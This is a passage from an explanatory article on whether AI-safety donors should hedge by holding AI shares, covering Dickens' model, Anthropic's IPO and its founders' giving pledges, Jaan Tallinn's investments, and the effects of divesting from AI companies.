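The factor portfolio favours shares with features that have been associated with high returns in the past, such as a low price or a recent rise. Dickens expected it to beat the market and found that hedging did worse than it even on optimistic assumptions. Hedging could beat world shares and bonds if AI progress was volatile enough. A hedge needed a correlation of at least 0.25 at 20% volatility, 0.3 at 15%, and 0.5 at 10%. Below 10%, no plausible hedge was good enough.

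To reach 30% volatility with world shares and bonds, a donor has to hold about $3.30 of assets for each dollar of capital. That is within the range of leverage reported for Situational Awareness, although this mix is far less volatile than shares in memory makers. If the assets fell 15%, the donor would still lose about half the capital, and a lender might then force a sale.

The advantage also depends on cheap loans. If borrowing cost 4% and the other assumptions stayed the same, the world portfolio would return 7.3% and the AI shares 7.6%. Interest rates have risen since 2022, which makes loans more expensive but also raises expected bond returns.

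Dickens offered several other reasons why the conclusion might be wrong. Donors who can't borrow should probably hedge, because they would give up little return. AI progress might become more volatile shortly before transformative AI, and hedgers would then profit if they still had time to spend the money. A different view of when money does the most good could also favour hedging, or it could do the reverse. In a version of the model where donors' wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, Dickens found no reasonable inputs for which hedging was the better choice.

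The strongest reason Dickens gives for owning AI shares is that someone who thinks the market underestimates AI can buy them for profit, rather than as a hedge. With AI progress at 10% volatility and a correlation of 0.2, AI shares would need to beat the market by only one percentage point a year to be a better choice than world shares and bonds. To be a better choice than the factor portfolio, they would need to beat it by ten.

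Dickens gave a 70% chance that safety donors should not shift money into AI shares as a hedge, and a 20% chance that the analysis had missed something critical. Hedgers have done well since then, because AI shares rose while many forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier. But one run of good years can't show whether the model is right, because it estimates the average result over many possible futures.

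### When most donors own the same thing

Many AI-safety donors already own a great deal of AI stock, though they didn't buy it as a hedge. In 2024 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about doing as much good as possible, warned them to prepare for a crash. Option prices then implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia shares would halve within a year. Other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall too, so donors might lose half their capital just as the public decided that people who warned about AI had fallen for a bubble. The writer, who had about half of their own stock portfolio in AI companies, took some consolation in the thought that a crash would probably mean slower AI progress and more time to make AI safe.

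*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that donations are probably needed most if AGI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably crash in that case. The main counterargument, which the post also gives, is that a crash would most likely mean AI had turned out to be less important than expected. The author thinks the technical evidence is against that.

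Who is right depends on which kind of world is more likely. The payoffs and chances below are invented.

| What happens | $100 of AI shares becomes | Good done per dollar | Chance if booms are likelier | Chance if crises are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls | $50 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| AI advances fast and share prices boom | $200 | 3 | 40% | 20% |
| AI causes a crisis and share prices crash | $40 | 5 | 20% | 40% |

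If booms are more likely, the AI shares produce 300 units of good on average, compared with 281 for a steady investment with the same average payoff, so the shares work as a hedge. If crises are more likely, the shares produce 220 units and the steady investment 228, because the donor loses money in the worlds where money would do the most good.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the IPO's offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* suggested that Anthropic's shares could create the largest concentration of effective-altruist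 wealth since FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The FTX founder's charity had been one of the effective altruism movement's biggest funders.

Every 1% fall in Anthropic's share price cuts the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion. That is about 27 times the $41 million granted in 2024 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money. Not all of the founders' money will go to AI safety, and some may never be given. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's listing documents call the pledges voluntary and revocable, with no fixed dates or recipients.

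The money may also arrive late. ABC News reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Their one earlier chance was in February 2026, when the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would have about a year and a half after spring 2027 to sell, choose projects and see researchers do useful work.

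Harris and Dickens argue that donors should treat one another's holdings as part of a single portfolio. If Anthropic's shares soar, its shareholders can fund the best safety projects themselves, so an extra dollar from another donor does less good. If the shares crash, good projects lose their funding, and a dollar from a donor with other assets could save them. Most people who invest to give should therefore avoid assets that other donors already own in large amounts. Harris and Dickens made an exception for people who give only to AI safety, who might plausibly hold 20% in AI shares. They wrote in 2022, before Anthropic's shares dominated the field's wealth.

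Donors who sell their AI shares could miss large gains, however. Suppose AI companies make up 5% of a market index, and transformative AI raises that to 50% while halving the value of every other company. AI shares would then be worth about ten times as much as before, while the index would be slightly down. A donor who had switched to the index would have about a tenth as much money as one who had kept the AI shares. The possible loss is smaller now that AI companies are a larger part of the market. If they make up 25% of the index, their shares can't do more than four times as well as the index.

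### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune from Skype, has funded leading AI labs and argued that governments should restrain them. He invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board. In 2021 he led the $124 million round that got Anthropic started. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reported that his Anthropic stake had made him a billionaire, although a 2023 profile had already called him one.

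In that profile, Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn said, "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn’t care." He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He liked having a lab focused on safety, but he called its creation "proliferation" because one more competitor could speed up the race. He turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted.

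By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. A nonprofit he co-founded had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab but was not sure anyone should be doing such work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that labs may use to train a model. A strict cap would probably reduce the value of his stake.

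In a later forum discussion, Tallinn summed up his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gave three reasons: well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, he gives more when he is richer, and his donations are needed more when AI advances faster. The first reason answers the objection that he is funding the danger, and the other two are the case for mission hedging.

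Critics doubted that first reason. One argued that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without Tallinn and another early investor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that their backing helped it win support from people who worried about AI. Tallinn replied that the founders could have raised as much from venture capital firms, perhaps on better terms, but conceded that investors who shared their concerns might have helped them recruit. He is probably right about the money, since other companies founded by people who left OpenAI did raise it from venture capital firms. The effect on recruiting, which he said was unclear to him, could matter more because a new lab depends on a few dozen researchers.

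If Anthropic could easily have replaced him, as his first reason implies, his money gave him little power to make the company promise anything in return.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe, and he feared that a stake would bias him. Tallinn took the concern about signaling approval seriously and discussed it with two of the best-known AI pessimists before he invested. It still wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused.

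Tallinn's stakes in start-ups are hard to sell, and he also agreed with the criticism that this makes the policy work poorly if AGI comes very soon. Anthropic's listing makes it easier for him to turn his shares into grants.

Moskovitz also has doubts. He now worries that Anthropic and AI are advancing too fast for society to control, the New York Times reported on the day of the listing (Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He told the newspaper that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety".

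### Who gets the money when someone buys a share?

A company receives money from a share purchase only when it sells new shares. When Tallinn invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, his money went to the company. Someone who buys an existing Nvidia share on the stock market pays the previous owner, not Nvidia.

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from selling new shares in its IPO, while existing shareholders who sold received about $2 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Nearly all the money paid in the offering therefore went to the company. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day, and anyone who bought at that price paid another investor instead.

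Even selling new shares does not always bring a company extra money. Google paid Anthropic about $10 billion for shares, but this reduced the financing Google had already promised by the same amount. The chip maker AMD's $2.5 billion purchase also counted towards an earlier commitment. Anthropic did get the cash sooner and without the original conditions.

A small buyer's money also makes less difference when a company already has plenty. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and still held $131 billion of it. If one saver had stayed out of the offering, someone else would almost certainly have bought the shares. Anthropic does need a lot of money, since about $71 billion of its spending commitments fall due within a year. But an investor's decision was far more likely to matter in 2021, when the company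 had little cash and few backers.

### Does selling shares slow AI down?

Hillebrandt thought that selling listed shares achieves almost nothing, because investors who don't share the seller's worries will buy them at nearly the same price. But the price has to fall slightly to persuade them, and a lower price makes it a little harder for the company to raise money or pay its staff in shares. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared selling shares to buying less meat. When one shopper gives up meat, the price falls slightly and other people eat a little more, but farmers still produce less than before.

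Harris and Dickens estimate that an extra dollar invested in an average company on the US stock market makes the company about $0.03 larger, and that the effect is smaller for the biggest companies. Selling $10,000 of Nvidia shares would therefore shrink Nvidia by less than $300.

*Analyzing divestment* (Christiano, 2019) nevertheless argued that many people should hold less of the companies they consider harmful, because selling the first dollars' worth costs them little. Suppose an investor has a well-balanced portfolio of $100,000, a risk aversion of 2, and AI shares whose returns differ from the rest of the portfolio's by about 20% a year. Moving a fraction w of the portfolio out of AI shares then costs about $4,000 × w² a year.

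| AI shares sold | Yearly cost to the investor | Most that AI companies shrink |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $10 | $150 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |

Selling ten times as much AI stock has ten times the effect but costs a hundred times as much, so the case for selling is strongest for small amounts.

A hedge also costs least when it is small, so the choice depends on whether a few extra shares do more harm than the good they make possible. Dickens's figures are a correlation of 0.2 between AI shares and AI progress, and volatility of 25% for the shares and about 14% for progress, which make the covariance worth about 0.7% a year. If the investor keeps the $5,000 of AI shares, the hedge adds the equivalent of about $35 a year to later donations, or $175 over five years. The purchase enlarges AI companies by $150, so the good and harm are roughly equal if a dollar held by an AI company does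 as much harm as a dollar of safety funding does good.

Most of a large technology company's spending has little to do with dangerous AI, so a donor who trusts safety research can reasonably keep the shares. Selling is the better choice for people who think that safety research achieves nothing, or that its findings mostly help the labs build more capable models, because they see no value in the later donations to offset the $150.
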